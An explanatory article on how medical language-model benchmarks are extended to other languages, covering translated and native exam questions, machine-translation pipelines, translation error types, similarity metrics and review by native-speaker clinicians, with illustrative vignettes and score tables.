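# Multilingual evaluation of medical language models: translated clinical cases and native-speaker review

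## How medical benchmarks are extended beyond English

Doctors and patients put medical questions to large language models in many languages, but most tests of the models' medical ability were first written in English. Researchers use multilingual evaluation to find out how well the same model does when the patient's story is in Swahili, Japanese or Spanish. They usually translate English test cases by machine, have native speakers or bilingual clinicians correct the wording, run the models on each version and compare the scores. Each of these steps can change the result, so a difference between two languages has more than one possible cause.

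A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with an agreed answer or a marking rule, that lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. The questions in medical benchmarks come from licensing examinations, hospital notes, scientific abstracts and letters from the public.

### Item formats

Many medical items rest on a clinical vignette, a short written description of a patient followed by a question such as the likely diagnosis. Here is an invented one:

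> A 58-year-old woman has had a tight feeling in her chest for 40 minutes. It began while she was climbing stairs and has not eased with rest. She denies shortness of breath. She has type 2 diabetes. She took two Tylenol half an hour ago without relief. Her temperature is 98.4°F and her blood glucose is 210 mg/dL. What is the most likely diagnosis, and what should she do now?

The expected answer is that she is having a heart attack and should call 911. Several details in the vignette are difficult to translate. "Denies" is hospital English for "says she does not have", and Tylenol is a North American brand of paracetamol. Most countries measure temperature in Celsius, and 911 reaches an ambulance in only a few of those countries.

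The same patient can appear in several kinds of item. A multiple-choice item adds four or five possible diagnoses and scores the letter that the model picks. Marking needs no judgement, but a model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of the items right. An inference item pairs two statements and asks how they relate. The vignette implies that the woman has a chronic illness (entailment), rules out that the tightness stopped when she sat down (contradiction), and leaves open whether she smokes (neutral). A free-text question has no options, so a person or a program must compare the model's answer with a reference answer.

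*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses all three formats in a benchmark of nine languages, with 300 multiple-choice items, 300 inference items and 400 free-text questions in each language. The correct label for one inference item depends on a single drug name. The premise describes a study of whether sucralfate prevents ulcers in rats, but the proposed conclusion attributes the effect to tubastatin A, so the label is contradiction. A translator who garbled either name could change the item without noticing.

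Two further formats come closer to a real encounter. In a simulated consultation, the model gets only the opening complaint, such as "my chest feels tight", and has to question a simulated patient to learn the rest. In a rubric-graded conversation, the model replies to the user's latest message, and the reply is marked against a list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points. For example, a reply might earn nine points for telling the user to call an ambulance and lose eight for advising her to wait until morning. An automated grader, which is a second language model, usually decides which criteria the reply meets. The best-known collection of rubric-graded conversations is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for Japan.

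### Higher-resource and lower-resource languages

Some languages have far more text for a model to learn from than others. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) cites statistics from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. In one crawl from late 2024, 43% of the pages were in English, 5.4% in German and 1.0% in Czech. Developers seldom disclose their training data, so these shares are only a proxy for it.

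The usual scale for comparing languages by available data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much unlabelled text (ordinary writing) and labelled data (data to which people have attached answers or categories) they have. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) gives English and Japanese as examples of class 5, Russian and Hindi of class 4, Urdu of class 3 and Zulu of class 2. *HealMed* treats classes 4 and 5 as higher-resource languages (English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) and classes 2 and 3 as lower-resource languages (Thai, Swahili and Zulu).

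The grouping is coarse, and it describes the general supply of text and data, which may differ from any one model's training data. It also leaves out the languages with the least data. Of the 2,485 languages on the scale, 2,413 are in classes 0 and 1, so Zulu is fairly well supplied by world standards.

### Collecting each country's own examinations

Researchers have four ways to obtain a medical test in another language. They can collect examination questions from a country where the language is spoken, translate one set of items into every language, use a template to generate cases from coded symptoms, or adapt both the wording and the medical content to the country.

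The most direct way to test a model in Polish is to give it the exam that Polish doctors sit. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes the final exam for medical graduates, which has 200 questions, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones, and a pass mark of 56%. More material is becoming available, and the examining bodies recently released the question sets for specialist pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. These questions need no translation because local examiners wrote them in the language that local doctors use, and they cover the country's own drugs and guidelines. However, they do not share a common scale with other countries' exams.

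*Towards building multilingual language model for medicine* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMedBench, which combines existing question sets in six languages into one benchmark of 53,566 questions, 8,518 of them reserved for testing. The scores below are for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and are only of historical interest.

| Language | Where the questions come from | GPT-4, % correct |
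|---|---|---|
| English | US medical licensing examination | 78.0 |
| Chinese | Medical board examinations in mainland China | 75.1 |
| Japanese | National medical licensing examination, 2018–2022 | 72.9 |
| French | Specialization diploma in pharmacy | 56.6 |
| Russian | Medical judgement questions with two possible answers | 83.6 |
| Spanish | Examinations for specialized posts in the health system | 85.7 |

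GPT-4's higher score in Russian than in English, and its much lower score in French, may reflect differences between the examinations rather than its ability in each language. Guessing yields 50% on the two-choice Russian questions and 25% on the four-choice English ones. A standard correction subtracts the guessing score *c* from the observed score *s* and rescales the remainder, (*s* − *c*) / (100 − *c*). The corrected scores are about 67% for Russian and 71% for English, which reverses the order of the two languages.

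PMC-LLaMA, a weaker model trained on English medical literature, scored 57.8% in Russian, 33.6% in English and 10.1% in French after light additional training on MMedBench questions. Russian was its best language by twenty points, but that score was only eight points above a coin toss. Its French score is lower than guessing would give on ordinary four-option questions, so the French items probably differ in form as well as in subject. Qiu and colleagues note that many questions in the benchmark have several correct options. A correction for guessing can account for the number of options, but no formula can determine how hard a French pharmacy question is compared with a Japanese licensing question, because the benchmark doesn't include the same question in both languages.

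A partial remedy is to translate each country's questions into English and test the model on both versions. *WorldMedQA-V* (Matos, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for 568 multiple-choice questions from Brazil, Israel, Japan and Spain, each with one medical image. Native-speaking clinicians from each country validated the extracted questions, the English translations and the finished items. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested but since superseded, scored 88% on the Japanese questions in Japanese and 58% on the Israeli questions in Hebrew.

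GPT-4o scored 30 points lower on the Israeli questions in Hebrew than on the Japanese questions in Japanese. Using the English version of the Israeli questions raised its score by only five points, to 63%. The other 25 points must come from the questions themselves or from the model's strength in Japanese. Even in English, the Israeli set produced somewhat lower scores than the other countries' sets.

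On the Brazilian questions, by contrast, the model scored higher in Portuguese (75%) than in English (67%). The English versions were translations, so any translation errors would tend to lower the English score. The advantage for Portuguese may therefore reflect the model's command of Portuguese or information lost in translation. Matos and colleagues also left the text inside the images untranslated, so some of the English items were only partly in English.

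Poland offers a better-controlled case, because its examination centre produces official English versions for foreign candidates. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) compares the two languages only on identical questions, because the complete Polish and English collections cover different sittings of the examination. The paper also shows two general weaknesses of examination questions. The first is that they become outdated as medical knowledge changes, and the researchers had to discard some for this reason. The second is that a model may have seen the questions and their answers during training, since 70% of the questions in the Polish final examination have come from a public database since 2022. If it saw them only in Polish, its Polish score will overstate its ability.

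### Translating one set of items

The alternative is to translate a single collection of questions into every language. Each original question is called a source item, and the language it is translated into is the target language. This produces parallel items, which are the same questions in two or more languages. A researcher can then count how many questions a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili. Because the questions are the same, the language gap is clearly defined as the model's score in English minus its score in the other language.

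*HealMed* follows this design, with 1,000 English items and their counterparts in eight other languages, for a total of 9,000. It keeps both the unedited machine translation of each item and a version that bilingual medical experts have corrected. Using the same items in every language gives more control but limits the benchmark's size. BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical texts originally written in nine languages, has more than 1.4 million samples, but its tasks differ from language to language.

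Translated questions keep the medical content of their sources. The HealMed items include questions from Spanish specialist examinations and American board examinations, as well as queries that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. The Zulu version therefore still describes health care in Spain and the United States. In the Spanish version, 150 of the 1,000 items come from two source collections derived from Spanish examinations, so their text was translated into English and then back into Spanish.

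Similarly, a perfect Japanese translation of the invented vignette would still describe a woman who takes Tylenol, has her temperature given in Fahrenheit and should call 911.

### Templates and localization

Researchers can also create multilingual cases without translating sentences. They record each patient as a list of codes from a standard vocabulary of symptoms, in which every code has an expert-checked name in each language. A program then inserts those names, with the patient's age and sex, into sentence templates written once for each language. Chimirri and colleagues built 4,917 rare-disease cases in ten languages this way. The woman with the tight chest would be described roughly as "58-year-old woman; present: chest tightness, raised blood glucose; absent: shortness of breath".

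Cases built from a shared vocabulary and a few sentence patterns are strictly parallel across languages, and experts need to check only the vocabulary and patterns instead of thousands of separate texts. This format avoids wording that is awkward to translate, such as a patient who "denies" a symptom. It also removes most of the language, including narrative details such as a flight of stairs, a duration of forty minutes or a painkiller that did not work. A model can recognise a list of technical terms without being able to follow a patient's story, so a small gap between languages on such cases may partly reflect how little there was to misunderstand.

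Localization changes more of the text, adapting drugs, guidelines, emergency numbers and insurance arrangements to the target country. In the cases that Hisada and colleagues prepared, for example, a Japanese patient calls 119. The localized test fits the place where people will use the model, but it no longer matches the English original item for item, so a difference between the two scores reflects both the language and the new content. Hisada and colleagues therefore advise against comparing their scores directly with those on the original HealthBench.

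No method of extending a benchmark provides both a strict comparison between languages and a good local fit. Researchers need parallel items, meaning the same questions in English and Swahili, to find out whether Swahili itself lowers a model's score. Testing whether the model would serve patients in Kenya requires local content, and researchers may then have to give up the comparison with English.

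### What a lower score may mean

Nearly all of this work relies on the inference that a lower score in a language means the model is less capable in that language. This is a reasonable starting point because models learn from text, and far more text exists in English than in Czech, let alone Zulu.

On the same questions from the Polish medical final examination, a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 51.3% in Polish and 64.7% in English. A version about nine times larger scored 80.9% in Polish and 82.6% in English. Both tests used the same official translation, so the translation alone cannot explain why the gap was 13 points for the smaller model and less than two for the larger one. At least part of the difference must come from the models.

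In spring 2024, Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* reported on an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The researchers took more than 2,000 health questions from English datasets, had them translated into Spanish, Mandarin Chinese and Hindi, and put them to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. Its answers were unacceptable for 10% of the English questions, 20% of the Spanish, 23% of the Chinese and about 45% of the Hindi. These results don't establish that GPT-3.5 was several times worse at medicine in Hindi than in English, because the translation, the questions' local fit, the grading or chance could also explain the gap.

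Translation is the most obvious way to extend a medical benchmark beyond English. Mohit Chandra, who co-led the study, acknowledged that faulty Chinese and Hindi translations could have contributed to the errors. Translation artifacts, which are features a text has only because it was translated, can change a model's score. If "denies shortness of breath" is translated as a refusal to discuss the subject, the case describes a different patient. Artifacts can also raise the score, for instance when the correct option is translated more fluently than the wrong ones. As *HealMed* points out, a lower score may reflect a weaker model, a faulty translation or both, and nobody can separate the two without expert review.

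Even when a benchmark is flawlessly translated, a model can lose points for adapting its answer to the patient's country. For example, a model that correctly tells a patient in Japan to call 119 is marked wrong if the answer key specifies 911. Treatment also varies between countries. Grzybowski and colleagues cite a comparison of 22 guidelines on low back pain from 15 countries, which found notable differences in their recommendations.

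Answers are harder to grade when a test is not multiple-choice. In the Georgia experiment, GPT-3.5 graded its own answers. Human assessors checked some of its grades, but a model that struggles with Hindi questions may also struggle to grade Hindi answers. Arun Thirunavukarasu, an Oxford ophthalmologist who was not involved in the study, wondered how closely human and automated graders would agree.

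Scores can be misleading even when the marking is mechanical. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, asked seven models in 21 languages whether the evidence supports certain health claims, and found accuracy of about 97% in English and 89% in Persian. They attribute most of the errors to the models' reasoning. But every claim in that part of the study was authorised, so "supported" was always the right answer. A model that was more cautious in Persian would therefore score lower in that language even if its medical knowledge were the same in both.

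These effects can occur together and in opposite directions, so equal scores in two languages do not prove equal ability either. Scores also vary somewhat by chance, both with the choice of questions and between runs of the same model. The 568 questions in *WorldMedQA-V* average 142 per country, and on 142 questions a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus eight points. With that many questions, a five-point gap like the one between Hebrew and English is a difference of about seven answers.

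## Machine translation of clinical cases

Translation is the first step at which a case's content can change. Researchers can use a dedicated translation system, such as DeepL or Google Translate, or a general-purpose language model. Either will produce fluent text for thousands of cases in a dozen languages at little cost. The accuracy of the text depends on the software, the language and the instructions.

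### A single instruction

The simplest way to translate a case is to paste it into a chat window with a one-sentence instruction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, did this with two invented consultation summaries, asking three language models to translate each one and "make sure no information is lost". They gave no list of preferred terms and no rules for abbreviations or units, to see what an ordinary user would get. Such an instruction leaves the handling of details such as brand names or Fahrenheit temperatures up to the model.

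A longer instruction can settle these choices in advance. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) told three models to act as an experienced radiologist and translator, to keep left and right, measurements, dates and units exactly, and to leave ambiguous abbreviations unchanged instead of guessing. The researchers found no confusion of left and right in the 15 translations (five reports by three models). But even with the same instruction, the models' average ratings from fifty radiologists ranged from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5.

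### The GlobMed pipeline

In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how they built GlobMed, a collection of more than 800,000 medical items in 20 languages. They started with 49,147 items from 11 existing datasets and discarded 3,222 that were incomplete, irrelevant or badly formatted. To choose a translator, they had medical experts compare three language models and two dedicated translation services. The experts preferred Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team later replaced with a newer version.

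One GlobMed item describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has felt burning on urination for a day. She has no fever and no tenderness at the costovertebral angle, the part of the back that lies over the kidney. The options are ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, and the correct answer is nitrofurantoin. An item like this goes through five steps:

1. A program that recognises medical terms marks them in the source text.
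2. The pipeline looks up each term in a multilingual dictionary of about 350,000 translation pairs, which the team compiled.
3. A language model receives the source text, the marked terms and their dictionary translations, and writes a draft.
4. An agent, meaning here a language model with a fixed role, compares the draft with the source and lists suggested changes.
5. Another agent receives the source, the draft and the suggestions, and writes the final version.

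The instructions require the translating model to copy numbers, decimal points and units exactly, keep most abbreviations, preserve the number of answer options and add no explanations. The critic must check the draft against similar rules.

The published translations of the item show that the models did not always follow their instructions, even with a critic to enforce them. The English text gives the woman's temperature as 97.7°F (36.5°C), but the French, Japanese and Portuguese versions omit the Fahrenheit value. The French, German and Portuguese versions use decimal commas, which the rules forbid, and the Korean version adds explanations of two units. None of this affects the answer, and French readers expect a decimal comma.

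The dictionary covers only Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, so it doesn't help with Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, where the translating model probably needs it most. In the Wolof and Yoruba versions of the item, the words "costovertebral angle" remain in English. This may not be a fault, since a doctor trained in English might use the English term. The critic is also less useful in these languages, because a model with a weak command of Wolof is likely to miss mistakes that a similar model made in the draft. Medical experts checked six languages and gave Yoruba the lowest accuracy ratings.

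### Errors that change a case

Translation researchers often classify errors using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a reduced version for general benchmarks in nine languages. A reviewer marks the faulty words, labels the error as accuracy or fluency, and records its severity, counting errors that change the meaning as major.

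In a clinical case, it also matters which part of the patient's story the translation changes. The examples in this table are invented, and each faulty translation has been translated back into English.

| Type of error | Source text | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The pain has not eased with rest | The pain has eased with rest |
| Numbers and doses | 0.5 mg | 5 mg |
| Timing | Methotrexate once a week | Methotrexate once a day |
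| Drug names | Hydroxyzine (for itching) | Hydralazine (for high blood pressure) |
| Abbreviations | MS, for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) | Multiple sclerosis |
| Idioms for symptoms | Pins and needles in her foot | Sharp objects in her foot |
| Omissions | She is allergic to penicillin | (sentence missing) |

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors in real translations from a children's hospital in Seattle. One translation left out the instruction to take rescue medication when symptoms worsen. Another called a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, a test tube. A list of what to expect after surgery included "changes in poetry" instead of "changes in sensation".

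Translation errors are harder to catch when the result still makes sense. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) studied German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English. DeepL translated *Mehrsklerosierung*, which refers to denser bone, as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. When the researchers compared several translation systems, they found recurrent errors in abbreviations, terminology, anatomy and diagnoses. Errors in negation and confusion of left and right were less frequent.

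A faulty translation changes a benchmark case but not its answer key. In the pregnant woman's case, the English text describes her examination as "notable for an absence of" tenderness over the kidney, an awkward phrase that a translation could easily turn into "notable for tenderness". The burning suggests a bladder infection if there is no tenderness, and nitrofurantoin treats that well. Tenderness means the infection has probably reached the kidney, where nitrofurantoin works poorly, so ceftriaxone becomes the best option. A model that picks ceftriaxone has then reasoned correctly from the translated text but is marked wrong.

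A translation can change the meaning of a number even when it copies every digit correctly. Suppose an English item describes a woman who swallowed 12,000 mg of paracetamol four hours ago. This is a dangerous overdose, and the correct answer is to measure her blood level and prepare the antidote. German and Portuguese use the comma as a decimal sign, so readers may take an unchanged "12,000 mg" to mean twelve milligrams, a harmless amount that would make reassurance the best answer. A careful model might suspect a mistake, since nobody takes so little. GlobMed's rule that numbers be copied exactly prevents errors such as 0.5 becoming 5, but it would cause the error in this case.

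Times of day raise a similar problem in Swahili, whose speakers traditionally count the hours of the day from dawn, so 8 a.m. is the second hour. A case might describe a man whose right arm went weak at 8 a.m. and who reached hospital at noon, four hours later. He is still within the usual limit of four and a half hours for a drug that dissolves clots. A literal translation puts the onset at "hour eight" of the morning, which many Swahili speakers would understand as 2 a.m. The delay would then be ten hours, and the correct answer would change from giving the drug to withholding it.

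Many translation errors do not affect the answer. If "cranberry extract" became "cranberry juice" in the pregnant woman's case, the answer would be the same. A model that saw the English question during training may also give the expected answer despite a faulty translation. The number of translation errors is therefore not a reliable measure of how many points a model loses because of them.

### Word overlap

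People cannot read 800,000 items closely, so researchers use automatic checks. The oldest common one is BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), which compares a translation with a reference translation, usually by a professional. It measures what share of the translation's single words (*p*₁) and of its sequences of two, three and four words (*p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄) also occur in the reference:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

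The factor *B* lowers the score of a translation that is shorter than the reference. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then *B* = e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* < *r*, and *B* = 1 otherwise. The score lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

The vignette about the woman with the tight chest has 70 words. Suppose a version matches the reference except that "has not eased with rest" has become "has eased with rest". All 69 of its words occur in the reference, as do 67 of its 68 two-word sequences, 65 of its 67 three-word sequences and 63 of its 66 four-word sequences. The brevity penalty *B* is 0.986, and the BLEU score is 0.96.

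A translation that no longer describes the same emergency can score 96 out of 100 on BLEU. A correct translation in different words can score far lower, because BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Two related metrics partly address this problem. chrF compares sequences of characters, which suits languages with many word endings, and METEOR accepts some synonyms. Li and colleagues point out that such metrics penalise a wrong dose and a change of style equally.

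### Sentence embeddings

Newer checks compare meaning instead of words. A program converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (√(*u*₁² + … + *u*ₙ²) × √(*v*₁² + … + *v*ₙ²))

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. LaBSE, a widely used embedding model, gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings across many languages, so researchers can use it to compare a Tagalog text directly with an English one.

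Embedding similarity also detects negation errors poorly. In a simplified embedding of three numbers, the first two could represent the subject of the text and the third whether the pain eased. If the correct text is (0.80, 0.59, 0.10) and the text without "not" is (0.80, 0.59, −0.10), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Real embeddings don't separate meaning so neatly, but the arithmetic is similar. Two texts about a 58-year-old woman with diabetes and a tight chest share nearly all their content, so a missing "not" has little effect on their similarity.

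### Back-translation

A researcher who knows no Swahili can have the Swahili text translated back into English and compare the result with the original. This requires no reference translation or Swahili speaker, so it is attractive for languages where both are scarce. However, it tests two translations at once, and the second can correct errors in the first, so the comparison can miss them.

Back-translation can miss the errors that literal translation causes. If "pins and needles" becomes the Swahili words for pins and for needles, a Swahili reader will picture an injury, but translating those words back gives "pins and needles", which matches the original exactly. Words left in English also come back unchanged, whether or not a patient would understand them.

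Language models can also repair errors when translating back, because they tend to produce the most sensible text. For example, the Seattle instruction said to check that the "test tube" is in the right place before each feeding. A model translating this back into English may infer from "feeding" that the text means a feeding tube. The English would then look correct, but the family's instructions would still say "test tube". Conversely, a good translation gets a poor score if the model makes a mistake translating it back.

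### Similarity scores for 22 documents in eight languages

Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of this kind in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*. Each of four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2) translated 22 English documents for patients, half about vaccines and half about cancer, into eight languages and then back into English. Of the 704 translation pairs, 702 were completed; a content filter apparently blocked the other two.

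The average LaBSE similarity between the original and the back-translation was above 0.92 for every model and reached 0.987 for Claude Opus 4.5. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, the two lower-resource languages, averaged 0.948, compared with 0.952 for Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.066).

Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that the models preserve medical meaning in both groups of languages, but they acknowledge that failing to detect a difference does not prove equivalence. They did find a difference using COMET, a program trained to predict how people would rate a translation. When COMET compared the models' translations with professional ones, it gave scores of 0.879 for the higher-resource languages and 0.837 for the lower-resource ones (*p* < 0.001).

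The professional translations are another reason to doubt the similarity scores. After back-translation they scored only 0.92 to 0.94, below the averages for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Those models are unlikely to translate more accurately than professionals in all eight languages. The professional translations probably scored lower because professionals rephrase the text for their readers, while a literal translation is easier to reverse. Scores also varied more by document type than by language group, averaging 0.984 for the cancer leaflets and 0.919 for the vaccine leaflets.

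To test whether a model was just reversing its own translation patterns, the researchers had other models do the back-translation, and the average score hardly changed. This rules out quirks of a single model but not patterns that all of them share, such as literal translation. The researchers also checked whether English words left in place had raised the scores, since the Tagalog versions kept 68% of the English medical terms. They found no link between the share of English terms and similarity when they combined the two lower-resource languages. Separately, the link was negative in Haitian Creole and weakly positive, but not significant, in Tagalog.

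High similarity scores show that the models did not produce nonsense, switch to another subject or lose most of a document, and a low score is a good reason to inspect a text. But a high score cannot show that a particular vignette still has the same correct answer, because a lost "not" or a wrong dose barely changes the score. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that their metrics may miss reversed instructions and invented doses. According to Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different*, several of them have argued elsewhere that the proper measure is whether patients understand the text and stay safe. For a benchmark, the equivalent test would be whether a clinician who reads only the translation chooses the same answer.

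The pilot study by Li and colleagues is much smaller, and its results are less encouraging. It used two summaries, a simple one for a patient and a complex letter between doctors, full of abbreviations. Three language models and three dedicated translation systems translated them into Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese, for a total of 34 translations (DeepL did not offer Vietnamese). In Chinese, BLEU scores were 0.42 to 0.52 for the simple summary and 0.24 to 0.27 for the complex letter. In Vietnamese, scores were only slightly lower for the letter, and in Arabic they were about the same or higher.

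With only one text of each type, it is unclear whether the Chinese result reflects complex letters in general or just this letter. Chinese also tends to score low on word overlap even when the meaning is preserved. In the study of 22 documents, Chinese had a BLEU score of only 15.5 out of 100 against professional translations, but its similarity scores were high. The Arabic scores may be biased in favour of machine translation because the professional translator started from a machine-generated draft. The drop in Chinese is still a reason not to assume that results from polished leaflets apply to dense clinical text, since many vignettes are more like the letter than the leaflet.

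### Counting errors by hand

Human reviewers can look for errors that similarity scores miss. An early example is *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (Delfani, Temizöz and colleagues, 2024), in which native speakers checked 100 sentences that Google Translate had produced in June 2023. They found nine critical errors in Arabic, seven in Romanian, three in Persian and none in Spanish or Turkish. The software has changed since then. *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026), a review of the field, describes a wider move from general fluency scores towards error categories with clinical meaning.

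Martos and colleagues provide the clearest counts for a lower-resource language. They took 34 sets of instructions that the Seattle hospital gave families in 2023 and 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored 148 sections of each version without knowing who or what had produced it. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could harm the patient, impair care or delay it.

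| Language | Machine translation, % | Professional translation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 7 |
| Vietnamese | 41 | 14 |
| Chinese | 52 | 20 |
| Somali | 92 | 13 |

The sections had roughly 30 to 80 words, about the length of a short vignette. If this system had translated a benchmark into Somali as badly as it translated these sections, most of the cases would contain a serious error, and a low score in Somali would be weak evidence of the tested model's ability. The professional translations also contained errors, so a reference translation is an imperfect standard for BLEU or COMET.

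These results look very different from those of Anyaegbuna and colleagues, even for the same languages. Vietnamese had a similarity score of 0.953 in their study, yet the Seattle reviewers found clinically important errors in 41% of the machine-translated Vietnamese sections. Language models of late 2025 may translate better than the system used in Seattle, which would explain part of the difference. The texts also differed, since real discharge instructions are less tidy than public leaflets, and the method of measurement probably matters too. Only a human count of errors in the newer models' translations, ideally of the same texts, could separate these explanations.

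*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compares translations of four short texts into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations and five in those by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate combined. These five errors were all in Albanian or Portuguese, mostly in abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis. With only 12 translations per tool and one reviewer per language, the absence of harmful errors for ChatGPT-4 is encouraging but weak evidence.

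Software that could pick out the translations that need a human reader would save much of this work. Seibold and colleagues tested BLEU, other automatic metrics and two language models acting as judges on 30 radiology reports that eight radiologists had all reviewed. A report counted as needing review if at least one radiologist had rated its translation poor or unusable. The researchers measured the probability that each method would rank a report needing review above one that did not, where guessing would score 0.5. The results ranged from 0.51 to 0.65, and none was distinguishable from guessing.

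Thirty reports are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A program the team trained on the radiologists' corrections did somewhat better at finding the passages that most of the radiologists had changed, with a score of 0.73. But training it still required people to correct translations first. Bilingual experts did similar work for *HealMed*, revising about 5% of the words in its machine translations.

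## Correction by native speakers and clinicians

Automatic checks miss many of the errors that change a clinical case, so teams building multilingual benchmarks also ask people to read the translations. Some readers only rate the text's quality, while others also correct it. The number of errors readers find depends on what they know, whether they can see the English source and how long they spend on each item.

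### What a reviewer receives and returns

Reviewers for *HealMed* received the English source item, its machine translation and written scoring criteria. They compared the two texts and gave the translation three ratings from 1 to 5. They rewrote anything inaccurate or unnatural and described the problem in a brief comment; otherwise, they kept the machine translation.

The ratings cover accuracy (the right meaning and the right medical terms), fluency (grammatical, natural, professional language) and completeness (nothing left out or added). According to examples in the instructions, translating "bachelor's degree" as "single man's degree" is an accuracy error, a grammatical sentence with slightly unnatural wording can still earn a 4 for fluency, and a translation that leaves out a methodology section loses points for completeness.

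Reviewers need the English source because many errors can't be detected from the translation alone. For example, if a Swahili translation omits a "not" and says that a woman's chest pain has eased with rest, the sentence still reads normally. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing the translation with the English or by noticing that the answer key no longer fits.

This kind of scale works better for a text with many small faults than for a good text with one serious fault. On the accuracy scale, a 4 allows minor errors that do not affect overall understanding, and a 2 means several important concepts are wrong. If a vignette is missing one "not", every medical term is right but one finding is reversed, so two careful reviewers could score it differently.

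Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, proposed a scale that handles this case better. It measures only how closely two texts match in meaning. One of their examples of a 2 out of 5 pairs a sentence about birds flying out of the nest with one about birds flying into it.

### Native speakers, clinicians and translators

Native speakers corrected the translated cases in AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations. A native speaker without medical training would notice phrases that sound wrong, such as "changes in poetry" in a list of what to expect after surgery, or "sharp objects in her foot" for tingling. She can also judge whether a patient with little schooling would follow the text. But she would probably miss hydralazine in place of hydroxyzine, because the sentence reads well with either drug.

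A bilingual clinician would see that a drug for high blood pressure makes no sense for itching. Clinicians can also tell from context whether "MS" stands for mitral stenosis or multiple sclerosis. They can work through a case to its answer, so if a translation error adds tenderness over the kidney to the case of a pregnant woman with burning on urination, a doctor will wonder why nitrofurantoin counts as correct. In some projects, physicians also rewrite the grading criteria. But a clinician who recognises a heart attack after two sentences may skim the rest and mentally supply a missing "not". Clinicians may also accept hospital jargon that a patient would not understand.

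Professional translators are practiced at comparing two texts sentence by sentence, so they are the most likely to notice a dropped sentence, a term translated in two different ways, or a comma that makes 12,000 mg read as 12 mg. But without medical training, they may choose a dictionary term that doctors never use. They also make mistakes, as the Seattle hospital's discharge instructions showed.

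### A two-stage review of 8,000 translations

The most thorough published review of a multilingual medical benchmark is that of *HealMed*, from August 2026. The team started from machine translations of its 1,000 English items into eight languages. Seven sets came from GlobMed, and GPT-5.5 produced the Thai set from a simple instruction without examples. The team recruited 23 physicians and other medical experts and spent two years building the benchmark. Two experts fluent in English and the target language handled each translation:

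1. The first reviewer compared the translation with the source, rated it, corrected it where necessary and commented on the problems.
2. The second reviewer rated the original machine translation on the same criteria, checked the first reviewer's corrections and fixed any remaining errors.

This produced two sets of ratings and one final text for each machine translation. The reviewers rated only the uncorrected draft, so the ratings cannot show how many errors remain in the final text.

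| Language | Words revised, % | Accuracy | Fluency | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.1 | 4.87 | 4.75 | 4.83 |
| Thai | 9.1 | 4.71 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| Japanese | 5.7 | 4.70 | 4.62 | 4.96 |
| Chinese | 5.2 | 4.73 | 4.51 | 4.98 |
| Portuguese | 2.7 | 4.74 | 4.84 | 4.93 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 4.50 | 4.57 | 4.63 |
| Zulu | 1.1 | 4.60 | 4.68 | 4.92 |
| Spanish | 1.0 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
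| All eight | 4.8 | 4.72 | 4.71 | 4.88 |

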